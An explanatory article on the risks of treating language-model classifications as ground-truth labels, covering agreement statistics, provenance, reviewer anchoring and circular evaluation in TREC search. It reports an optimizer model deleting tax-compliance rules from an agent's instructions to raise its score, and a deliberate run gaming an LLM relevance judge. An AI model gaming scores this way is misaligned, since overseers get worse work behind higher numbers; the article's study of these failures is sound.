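# Language Model Classifications as Reference Labels for Human Judgments

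## Reference labels and questions that experts decide by judgment

A reference label is the answer an organization treats as correct when it scores a person or a machine. Computer scientists usually call it ground truth or a gold label, and medical researchers call it a reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists ground truth and gold standard as synonyms for reference standard in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*.

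For decades, moderators, nurses, engineers, or crowds of paid workers wrote these labels. Many organizations now use a language model instead, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Trained experts disagree on some of the questions these models are given. The effect of switching to a model depends on what the labels are used for and how good the human-written labels were.

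### What the labels are for

A social network with a rule against harassment might pay reviewers to mark several thousand posts as breaking the rule or not. To train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into those two groups, engineers adjust it until its answers match the reviewers' marks as closely as possible. To test it, they run it on marked posts they held back from training and count the matches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes to managers the same two uses of ground truth, which in this example is the reviewers' marks.

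Supervisors at the company can also mix labeled posts into a human reviewer's queue and score the reviewer by the same count. The company may also publish a figure that depends on someone's labels, such as the share of all views that went to rule-breaking posts. If a label is wrong, the classifier learns the mistake and then scores well for repeating it, a reviewer who got the post right loses a point, and the published figure is inaccurate.

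### Outside answers and judgment calls

Some questions have an answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion. For example, someone can check whether a pump has failed by looking at it. Other questions require judgment. If a pump still runs but vibrates more than it did last month, two competent engineers may disagree about how severe the fault is, and no instrument will settle the disagreement.

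The same contrast appears in content moderation and medicine. A platform's logs show whether an account posted one link 400 times in an hour, but people have to judge whether a sarcastic post about a neighbor amounts to harassment. A nurse can read a patient's blood oxygen off a sensor, but has to judge how long a patient with chest pain can safely wait. McHugh, writing on rater reliability in *Biochemia Medica*, contrasts the survival of sepsis patients, which data collectors can hardly get wrong, with the redness around a wound, which they need training and regular checks to assess. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises that one careful grader is enough to check whether a software call succeeded, but that judging harmfulness or tone takes several, because graders will often disagree.

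Later events don't always show whether a judgment was right. If a patient with chest pain sees a doctor within five minutes and recovers, nobody learns what a two-hour wait would have done. In other cases the answer can be checked, but checking is expensive, so an organization may treat the question as a judgment call anyway. A biopsy can show whether a spot on a mammogram is cancer, but no hospital takes a biopsy from every woman it screens, so a radiologist's opinion is often used instead.

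### Measuring errors and agreement

Three measures describe a labeler's errors relative to a reference. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the labeler flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the labeler flags. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases.

Precision depends heavily on how common the cases are. For example, if a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, then among 10,000 posts with 1,000 violations it correctly flags 900 posts and wrongly flags 450, for a precision of 67%. Among 10,000 posts with only 100 violations, the same classifier correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, and precision falls to 15%.

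All of these measures assume that someone knows the true cases. For judgment calls people often fall back on comparing labelers with each other. Say two reviewers each classify the same 100 posts:

| | Reviewer B: violation | Reviewer B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: violation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewer A: no violation | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, which sounds respectable. But each reviewer flags 30% of posts, and two people who flagged 30% at random would also agree quite often: on a violation in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and on a non-violation in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, together 58%. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this part:

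kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers' agreement was 22 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 42.

One could also treat Reviewer A as correct and report that Reviewer B has a sensitivity of 20/30, or 67%, and a false positive rate of 10/70, or 14%. The arithmetic is right, but these terms imply that A is the authority, and nothing in the table establishes that. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that manufacturers use the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" when the comparison is not with a reference standard.

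The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone, because a good overall figure can hide very poor agreement on the positives. This problem is common because violations are usually rare. If two reviewers of 100 posts agree that 1 is a violation and 95 are harmless, and each flags 2 posts that the other doesn't, they agree 96% of the time. Yet each has flagged only one of the three posts that the other flagged. Kappa is about 0.31, which partly reveals the problem that the 96% figure hides.

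### Human labels were already constructed

Human labels were already imperfect before models began to supply labels. Remote-sensing specialists have used the phrase "ground truth" since the 1960s for measurements taken at ground level, as opposed to interpretations of a distant image. Many labels in machine learning are themselves interpretations. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth results from choices about whom to ask, which categories to offer and what to record, and that different choices would have produced a different ground truth.

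The plainest example from Högberg and colleagues is a dataset of mushrooms that researchers have used for decades to test classifiers. Its labels, edible or poisonous, come from a field guide. The guide also listed mushrooms of unknown edibility, and the dataset's maker labeled those poisonous, which is sensible for a forager. But the dataset does not record which ones they were, and a classifier that labels one of them edible is marked wrong even if it is in fact edible. The number of categories also affects measured accuracy. A team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types got 74% accuracy, and got 92% after merging the types into 5 and training again. Högberg and colleagues note that nobody can say which set of labels is right without knowing what the map is for.

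The choice of reference labels can change what a study concludes about people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students marked 50 knee X-rays as showing osteoarthritis or not, once with a deliberately imperfect AI assistant and once without. Measured against the labels that came with the public image collection, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images without seeing those labels, and placed 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the remaining 27 images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the assistant, a difference that could be due to chance.

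Dropping almost half the images makes any effect harder to detect, so the second result is weaker evidence than it looks. But the gain was also not statistically significant when the researchers kept all 50 images, whether they counted the doubtful ones as healthy or as diseased. Agreement among the panel's members was also low before they met to discuss the hard cases, with a kappa of 0.18 (in a version for more than two raters) on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on whether disease was present. Baltay and colleagues therefore call the panel a competing reference and do not claim that it is better.

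### A hospital tests five AI tools

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) give the most detailed account of an organization discovering this for itself. For 11 months in 2019, they followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. All the managers were practicing or medically trained specialists. One tool estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, one outlined brain tumors, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and two looked for breast cancer.

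The tools' reported accuracy was excellent. Developers mostly gave it as an AUC, which measures how well a tool's outputs match the reference labels across all possible cut-off points; 1.0 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no better than chance. The bone age tool scored 0.989. The managers asked sensible questions about who had supplied the labels and how many years of experience those people had, and were satisfied with the answers. They then piloted the tools on the hospital's own cases, with labels from the hospital's own experts, and all five performed worse than the managers had expected.

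The managers then looked for the reason in the labels instead of the tools. They found that the radiologists who read images for the mammography tool's evaluation had judged each one without the patient's earlier images, to keep the comparison with the machine fair. In ordinary practice, failing to look at earlier images counts as malpractice. The breast ultrasound tool worked from two cropped pictures, while a doctor would also weigh the patient's history. Lebovitz and colleagues describe a gap between know-what, the conclusion an expert writes down, and know-how, the practices the expert uses to reach a conclusion worth trusting. A label records only the conclusion. The managers also began to doubt their own conclusions ("I have no idea how good we [experts] are," one of them said), since radiologists at the same hospital often read the same image differently.

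The pilots do not prove that the tools were bad. The mammography tool's developers used biopsy results as their reference, but the hospital's pilot relied mainly on one radiologist's reading, so the tool may have been marked wrong for disagreeing with a weaker standard. In the chest pilot, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" because they did not want such cases at the top of the urgent list, so the correct answer changed even though the X-rays did not.

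The managers still went forward with three of the five tools. They included the one for brain tumors because the hospital's existing way of measuring tumors was so poor that even a flawed tool looked like an improvement. This case involved a single department and image classifiers, not language models. But the problem was with the labels, and evaluating a language model on expert judgments requires labels of the same kind.

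### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long distinguished reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, whether the same person or someone else repeats it. It is valid if it captures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Kappa measures only reliability, and as the FDA guidance points out, two tests can agree and both be wrong.

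In the table of 100 posts, the two reviewers disagree on 20. If every post has one right answer, at least one reviewer is wrong on each of those 20, so at least 20 of the 200 labels are errors. This is only a minimum, because both reviewers may also have misread any of the 80 posts they agreed on.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make the point more general by writing each label as a sum:

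label = true value + difficulty of the case + tendency of the labeler + momentary slip

Slips from tiredness or distraction tend to cancel out over many labels. A labeler's consistent tendency, such as strictness, partly cancels out if many different people do the labeling. If something about the case itself misleads everyone in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the error. When a single language model labels everything, its tendency also affects every label, and there are no labelers with different tendencies to compare it with.

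Suppose a rule forbids using a slur to attack someone, and a model flags every post that contains a slur. Of 100 posts, 20 contain one, and in 8 of those the writer is quoting abuse they received. Two runs of the model give identical labels, so agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but 8 of the 20 flags are wrong, so precision is 60%. With 8 errors in 100 labels, the model may well do better than the two human reviewers, whose combined error rate is at least 10%. But neither comparing the runs nor labeling a million more posts the same way would reveal those 8 errors.

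The usual remedy is to check the model against people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers have done this for LLM judges, which are language models that grade or classify the output of other systems. Early studies mostly showed that a judge's scores correlate with human scores, and assumed that the human scores were sound. One popular benchmark is a set of human ratings of news summaries. The raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers who later tested language models on the benchmark had them rate one summary at a time or choose between two, sometimes on a scale from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100. Some rewrote the definition of fluency, and one team left it out. The models and the people therefore answered somewhat different questions, and one cannot tell from the correlation between their scores which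 of them, if either, measured fluency.

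## How a model's classification becomes the official label

An organization can make a language model's answers official without deciding to. Suppose the social network with the harassment rule has two million unlabeled posts. Its staff compare a model's answers with reviewers' decisions on 500 posts and judge the agreement good enough. The model then labels the rest, and an engineer stores its answers in the database field that used to hold the reviewers' decisions. A year later, a colleague who needs to test a new classifier or score a new reviewer uses the labels in that field, assuming they are expert judgments.

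Even if everyone involved acted sensibly, each step leaves some information about the answers out of the record, and the colleague at the end can't recover it.

### The pilot

The idea of using a language model to label text took hold in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation. They trained political science students to label the texts for relevance, topic, stance and framing, and treated the students' labels as correct. Then they gave the same instructions to ChatGPT and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average. A ChatGPT label cost about a third of a cent, roughly one-thirtieth of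 the crowd price, and the researchers suggested that this might make it possible to label entire samples or create large training sets.

The comparison could not show whether ChatGPT was better than the students, because it treated their labels as the correct answers. Gilardi and colleagues also calculated accuracy only on texts where both students had chosen the same label. The students agreed on 79% of texts on average, so this excluded roughly a fifth of them. This is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but the resulting accuracy applies only to texts that two trained people found clear. ChatGPT probably did worse on the others, since its accuracy was generally lower on tasks where the students agreed less. Someone who later sees only that the model was 83% accurate at spotting political tweets would not know that this figure excludes the tweets the students disagreed on.

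In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* described how a platform could go from a pilot to full deployment. Policy experts write a rule and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the rule and clarify the wording. They repeat this until they are satisfied, then use the model at scale. OpenAI argued that this method cut the time for a policy change from months to hours, applied rules more consistently and spared moderators from looking at disturbing material. It also said people should keep monitoring the results. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reported that, in OpenAI's own test, the model did about as well as lightly trained moderators, but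 well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested, often by a small margin.

Rewriting an unclear rule is useful, since it probably confused people as well. But once the experts have reworded the rule while looking at these examples, they can no longer use agreement on the same examples to judge how the model will handle new posts. The finished rule also doesn't show which experts originally disagreed with the model, or why. Some of them may have had a good reason that the new wording leaves out.

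### Good enough for what?

After the pilot, someone has to decide whether the agreement is high enough. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) describe how they decided in *FACTUM*. They were building a detector for bad citations, cases where a language model writing a long report cites a document that doesn't support the claim. To train and test the detector, they had one of Meta's large open Llama models label the citations of two smaller Llama models. Two people then checked 100 randomly chosen labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the two people and averaged 0.68 between the large model and the people. Dassen and colleagues concluded that the model was a reliable proxy for human judgment and used its labels for all 873 citations in their final dataset.

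The judge's agreement with the people was nearly as high as their agreement with each other, and the sample was random. But a kappa of 0.68 allows for more error than the word "reliable" suggests. The judge labeled 23% of the citations in the full dataset bad. If the judge and the people both flagged citations at that rate in the sample, they disagreed on about 11 of the 100 cases, and the people accepted about a quarter of the citations that the judge labeled bad. The sample is also small, so by the usual approximation the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.86.

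One of Dassen and colleagues' main results is that, for the larger of the two models, their detector's precision was 33%, against 20% for an earlier method. Both percentages are the share of flagged citations that the judge also labeled bad. The detector may well be better than the earlier method, but these figures don't show how often a person would agree with it. The abstract reports the improvement over earlier methods without mentioning that a model supplied the labels.

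A single agreement figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Search engine testing is a good example, since it requires judging whether each returned document is relevant to the query. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites work at Microsoft's Bing in which model labels were at least as accurate as those of human annotators. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) notes that in 2024 one part of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organized by a US government institute, used a language model to evaluate retrieval.

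*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reviews research that found the model's labels could replace human ones in that evaluation for comparing whole systems. The same research found that models rate documents as more relevant than people do. If the model inflates every search engine's scores equally, the best engine still comes first, but a company that used these labels to announce that 80% of its results were relevant would be overstating the share. The ranking can also be wrong, because model labels can inflate some systems' scores more than others. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* describes an experiment by Clarke and Dietz in which the labels could be biased toward systems that themselves use a language model to reorder results.

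A model's labels can be good enough for one team to choose between two search engines but not for another team to reuse in a published percentage. To avoid misusing them, the second team would need to know what the first team approved them for, but stored labels rarely include that information.

### The model labels everything

During the pilot, at least one person and the model label each case. Once the model labels the whole collection, most cases have only the model's label. OpenAI says a platform with a lot of data can also use GPT-4's predictions to train a much smaller and cheaper model. The smaller model's answers are then two steps away from the experts' labels, which cover a handful of examples.

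Some researchers skip the pilot. In *CLAWS*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect whether a language model's solution to a contest mathematics problem was wrong, typical or creative. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, labeled the 46,528 solutions, and no person checked a sample. Kim and colleagues explained that experts would have cost too much and that earlier studies had validated language models as judges of creativity.

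The argument about cost is sound for the full set, since experts would have needed almost 3,900 hours at five minutes a solution. But they could have checked 300 solutions in 25 hours. The appeal to earlier studies is weaker. Of the two studies Kim and colleagues cite, one is about creative writing. The other is about mathematics, and they followed its procedure but replaced one of its judges with a newer model. The newer model may be better at mathematics, as they say, but nobody had compared its judgments of creativity with a mathematician's.

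The judges could check whether a solution reached the right answer by comparing it with human-written ones, but whether it is creative is a judgment call. Kim and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.741 between the two models as evidence that the creativity labels were reliable. This shows that the models mostly agreed with each other, but both could have mistaken an unusual notation for a new idea. A correct solution counted as creative if either model called it creative. Kim and colleagues chose this rule to avoid missing real creativity, but it means the final labels don't distinguish solutions that both models called creative from those that only one did.

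### One field for every kind of label

When model labels enter a field that already holds human ones, three quite different histories can produce the same entry:

| Post | Stored label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Harassment | Two of three reviewers chose it, and the third disagreed |
| B | Harassment | The model chose it, and nobody looked |
| C | Harassment | The model suggested it, and a reviewer clicked "approve" |

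Most databases of this kind need only the first two columns, so the third is easy to leave out. It is part of what archivists and data managers call provenance, the record of who or what produced a label, when, under which rules and using what information. Even a small convention helps, such as when *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* calls what people produce "judgements" and what models produce "labels".

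*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) shows how quickly the origin of labels can be lost. Wahi, an engineer who runs systems that rewrite their own instructions to score higher, needed a benchmark for code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of source code on a five-point scale and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to score the other 39 directories. All 54 sets of scores became the reference for testing an LLM judge.

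Wahi acknowledges that the paper uses the arrangement it argues against, and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark. The paper declines to call the scores expert human labels because most of them are not, but two sections later it describes the same benchmark as "54 expert-labeled repositories."

Mixing human and model labels makes one of Wahi's results hard to interpret. After tuning on the 15 directories that people had scored, the judge matched the human scores exactly 80% of the time. On all 54 directories, it matched the reference only 51.9% of the time. These figures imply about 12 matches among the 15 directories and 16 among the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to tuning too closely on a small subset, a risk that also arises in OpenAI's procedure when experts rewrite a rule around a small golden set. That is plausible, but some of the drop may have occurred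 because a model labeled the other 39 directories and scored them differently from how the engineers would have. Readers can see this problem because Wahi says which labels came from people. Given only the 54 scores, they would see a judge that was right about half the time and have no reason to question where the reference labels came from.

In a second case from Wahi's work, software acted on labels that nobody rechecked. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as violating company policy or not, and had added written comments. The program that imported their decisions stored a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses required by law in its jurisdiction, and the program stored it as compliant.

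An AI agent that Wahi was testing correctly flagged the missing clauses, but this counted as a false alarm because of the stored label. An optimizer, a second model that rewrites the agent's instructions to raise its score, then deleted the tax-compliance rules from them. The agent scored higher but became worse at reviewing contracts.

Wahi's systems are internal, so outsiders cannot reproduce these results. The bug was an ordinary software error, and a model's mistaken label would have entered the field by a different path but had the same consequences from there. The optimizer used the stored label as the truth, as a later human user might have. The contract case was also easier to catch than a model's error would be, because a reviewer's comment contradicted the label. If only a model had read the agreement, there might have been no such comment.

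### When a person approves the suggestion

Many teams have a reviewer accept or change each label the model suggests, and the database records the final label under the reviewer's name. This catches some errors, but people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If the reviewer would have chosen a different label without seeing the model's suggestion, the name in the database is misleading about where the label came from.

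Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment on this with 410 crowd workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and 200 from conversations in Boston. Workers marked which themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or help from a community organization. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

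One group worked without help. Others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 in one of three forms: a line under the excerpt, the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or tags already highlighted on the answer form. Another group saw tags from a Llama model.

The suggestions did not save time. Unassisted workers on the New York excerpts averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, and assisted workers averaged between 66 and 91. Part of the difference may be because assisted workers were also asked to rate the suggestions. Assisted workers on these excerpts also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, although they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unassisted workers.

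Workers mostly took GPT-4's suggestions. When they couldn't see its tags, a majority of workers chose 40% of them. When they could, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on the form. With the highlighted form, all five workers chose 38% of the tags, compared with 8% without suggestions. This higher agreement would also raise kappa and similar measures, so a team that relied on agreement among its reviewers would think its labels had improved.

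Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. For example, a classifier with a precision of 67% and a sensitivity of 90% has an F1 of about 0.77. Llama's average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.44 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's average rose similarly, from 0.47 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the increases came entirely from the change in reference labels.

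The suggestions also changed the apparent content of the conversations. Unassisted workers labeled four of the New York excerpts as mentioning basing a vaccine decision on data, making it the rarest personal motive in the study. Workers who saw GPT-4's tags applied that label to 19 excerpts, and the motive tied for second place. A health department that used the assisted labels to plan a campaign might put more money into publishing statistics.

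These results do not prove that the assisted labels were worse. The workers were not specialists and agreed only moderately when they worked alone, so the suggestions may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for example, had people and models infer facts about speakers from text, and reports that a model recognized a speaker as vegetarian from a remark the human annotators had missed. Because the labels are judgment calls, nobody can look up whether a worker who accepts a tag has been corrected or misled. Telling the two apart requires an experiment in which the researchers know that some suggestions are wrong.

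### Experts and wrong suggestions

Medical researchers have run such experiments on trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

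Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

This study did not use a real AI product, and the researchers chose the number of wrong suggestions, so it does not show how often a working tool would mislead anyone. Other experiments suggest a similar effect, however. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, and incorrect advice left them less accurate than they had been with no advice.

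In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians received a model's list of possible diagnoses for patients with rare blood diseases. Less experienced physicians became more accurate, but specialists did not improve. When the model's answers were biased, much of the benefit disappeared.

The best evidence against a general pull toward the model's judgment comes from a randomized trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. A classifier did hardly better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in the diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans that the two groups recorded.

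The trial is reassuring about doctors who examine a patient and then write their own notes. But a reviewer who approves labels sees a finished answer in the form the database requires, and accepting it takes less effort than changing it. The radiologists' situation was closer to this. None of these studies tested experts who approve a language model's labels for hours at a time, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

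Teams that build datasets with experts often cannot measure how much a model's suggestions influence the experts' labels. *ROBoto2* (2025) presents a system in which experts rate clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in how a trial was run that could distort its result. The experts see the model's rating and can change any part of it. The developers can count the changes, but they acknowledge that the model may also have influenced the ratings the experts left unchanged, and they did not try to measure this. An expert may leave a rating unchanged after studying the trial and agreeing, or simply because the suggestion seemed plausible.

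If reviewers accept nearly everything, the review adds little. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recounts that search researchers had human judges edit relevance labels suggested by a model and found no obvious benefit over letting the model work alone. The same survey mentions a deployment in which trained assessors regularly label cases themselves so that the company can compare their answers with the model's. *WhoSaidIt* avoided the problem by showing annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own first judgment.

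### Models that nobody mentioned

Model answers can also enter the field when an organization thinks it is paying people to do the work. Crowd workers are paid per task, which gives them a reason to use a chatbot because it is faster than reading. One 2023 estimate was that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment platform, said they had used one to answer open-ended questions.

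Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed such answers. Most of the 44 had expected the problem and taken precautions. When they found such answers, 25 removed at least some of them, 12 kept some with a warning label, and 6 kept some without any special treatment. Anyone who later uses those six researchers' data will have no sign that part of it came from a model. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to answer parts of it. The respondents were mainly language-technology researchers who chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

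The survey covered written answers, and model use may be harder to notice in classifications. The researchers who caught it mostly relied on a typical AI writing style, answers that resembled each other, and unusually fast work. A worker who asks a chatbot whether a post is harassment and then ticks a box leaves no writing style to recognize, and similar answers from several workers look like good agreement. Speed is the only clue left, and a worker can hide it by waiting before submitting the answer.

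A team that compares a model with human labels in a pilot assumes that people produced those labels. If a third of the workers consulted a similar model, the pilot will overstate how well the model agrees with people, and the team will approve it partly because it agrees with the model the workers used.

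## Why test scores mislead when a model supplied the correct answers

Suppose the social network tests a new classifier on posts that a language model labeled, and the classifier matches 95% of the labels. An engineer would probably report that it is 95% accurate. If some of the labels are wrong, its real accuracy could be well below that, and a better classifier might have scored lower. How far the score is off depends on how many labels are wrong and how many of those mistakes the classifier also makes.

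### The arithmetic of agreement

Take a yes/no task, such as deciding whether a post breaks the harassment rule, and assume that each post has one right answer. The system under test is right with probability a, and the reference label is right with probability b. The two match when both are right. They also match when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, so that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is also mistaken, then

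measured score = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the reference labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect system scores 0.90, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

If the system and the reference tend to get the same posts wrong, this formula no longer holds. A more general one starts from the fact that they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

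measured score = 1 − system's error rate − reference's error rate + 2 × share of posts both get wrong

A system that is only 85% right, but makes every mistake the reference makes, scores 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.95. In a test of 1,000 posts, the three systems compare as follows:

| System | Its mistakes | Mistakes it shares with the reference | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
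| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Good, with independent mistakes | 50 | 5 | 95% | 86% |
| Mediocre, with shared mistakes | 150 | 100 | 85% | 95% |

Errors in the labels limit how high a system can score by being correct. A system can score above 90% on this test only if more than half of its mistakes are also mistakes in the labels. Each percentage point of overlap between the system's errors and the labels' errors raises the score by two points. Together, these effects can reverse a ranking, and here the worst of the three systems scores highest.

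### Search engines as a test case

The best-documented dispute about this problem concerns search engines. At TREC, the US government's series of search evaluations, teams submit "runs", the ranked lists of documents their systems return for a set of test queries. Human assessors read the top documents and grade how relevant each one is.

For the 2024 evaluation, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the documents, using an open-source tool called UMBRELA (*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, 2024). They ranked 77 runs from 19 teams on 27 queries that assessors had graded without any help from the model, once by the human grades and once by the model's. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical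 rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

Tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on only about one pair in 18. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's grades could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well a run performs overall. Agreement was much weaker on single queries, where tau averaged 0.55. The researchers had no second human assessor for the same queries, so they could not say how much two people's rankings would have differed.

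Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked again at the same data and also found a tau of 0.89 across 75 systems. Among the 20 systems that people rated best, tau fell to 0.51, with about 24% of pairs ranked in opposite orders. A high tau is easy to reach when some systems are very bad, because any judge can separate those from good ones. Researchers who want to show progress have to beat the best systems, where the model's judgments were much less reliable.

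Some of this drop would occur with any judge. The best systems have similar scores, and with only 27 queries, chance will reorder some of them, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. Without a second set of human grades, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the model.

Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit model grading. The team pooled the top documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o judge them, and sorted them by its judgments. The run came fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human grades. Because it was a deliberate attack, it does not show how often ordinary entrants benefit in this way. But ordinary entrants might do something similar, because re-sorting by a model's relevance grades can improve a ranking. The team's second run did this to a standard ranking and raised it from ninth to fourth place by human judgment.

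Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing this by re-sorting all the teams' results by UMBRELA's grades and scoring them with the same grades. The re-sorting improved the systems according to the human assessors, but UMBRELA's scores were no longer a reliable way to tell which systems were better. Among the top 60, tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 5 it was −0.40, which means that the two rankings disagreed on 7 of the 10 pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones.

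The simulation is an extreme case of circular evaluation, since every system had access to the exact labels later used to score it. Medical researchers call a similar flaw incorporation bias. A real developer would more likely use a related model or a similar prompt, so the overlap would be smaller.

Soboroff (2024) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that if a model writes the answer key, no system can score higher than that model. A better model will appear worse, because it is marked wrong wherever it corrects the old model's mistakes.

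Soboroff accepts that human answer keys also impose a ceiling, and regards "super-human" scores on such tests as measurement error, so the ceiling alone is no reason to prefer human keys. His stronger point is that the model that writes the key is usually also a component of the systems under test, so they share its mistakes. The arithmetic supports this. A better model whose mistakes are independent of the key's will score below systems that copy the key, though it will still score above weaker systems whose mistakes are also independent.

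### Where the dispute stands

Soboroff also coauthored the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, so the two sides were never entirely separate. Clarke and Dietz wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) with seven other researchers, including another of that study's coauthors. The nine researchers accept that model judgments have a place in search evaluation. They list more than a dozen ways the judgments can mislead, and propose ways to measure and limit the damage.

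TREC has used both methods. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which people again graded the documents. The assessors looked in each document for subtopics from a list that a model had drafted and people had reviewed and edited. Human assessors also graded relevance in another 2025 track, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026).

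Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), who entered that year, report in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* that the official scoring of search results counted a document as relevant if its UMBRELA grade was at least 2. Their own system gave UMBRELA's instructions to two other models and submitted a document when either model gave it at least a 2.

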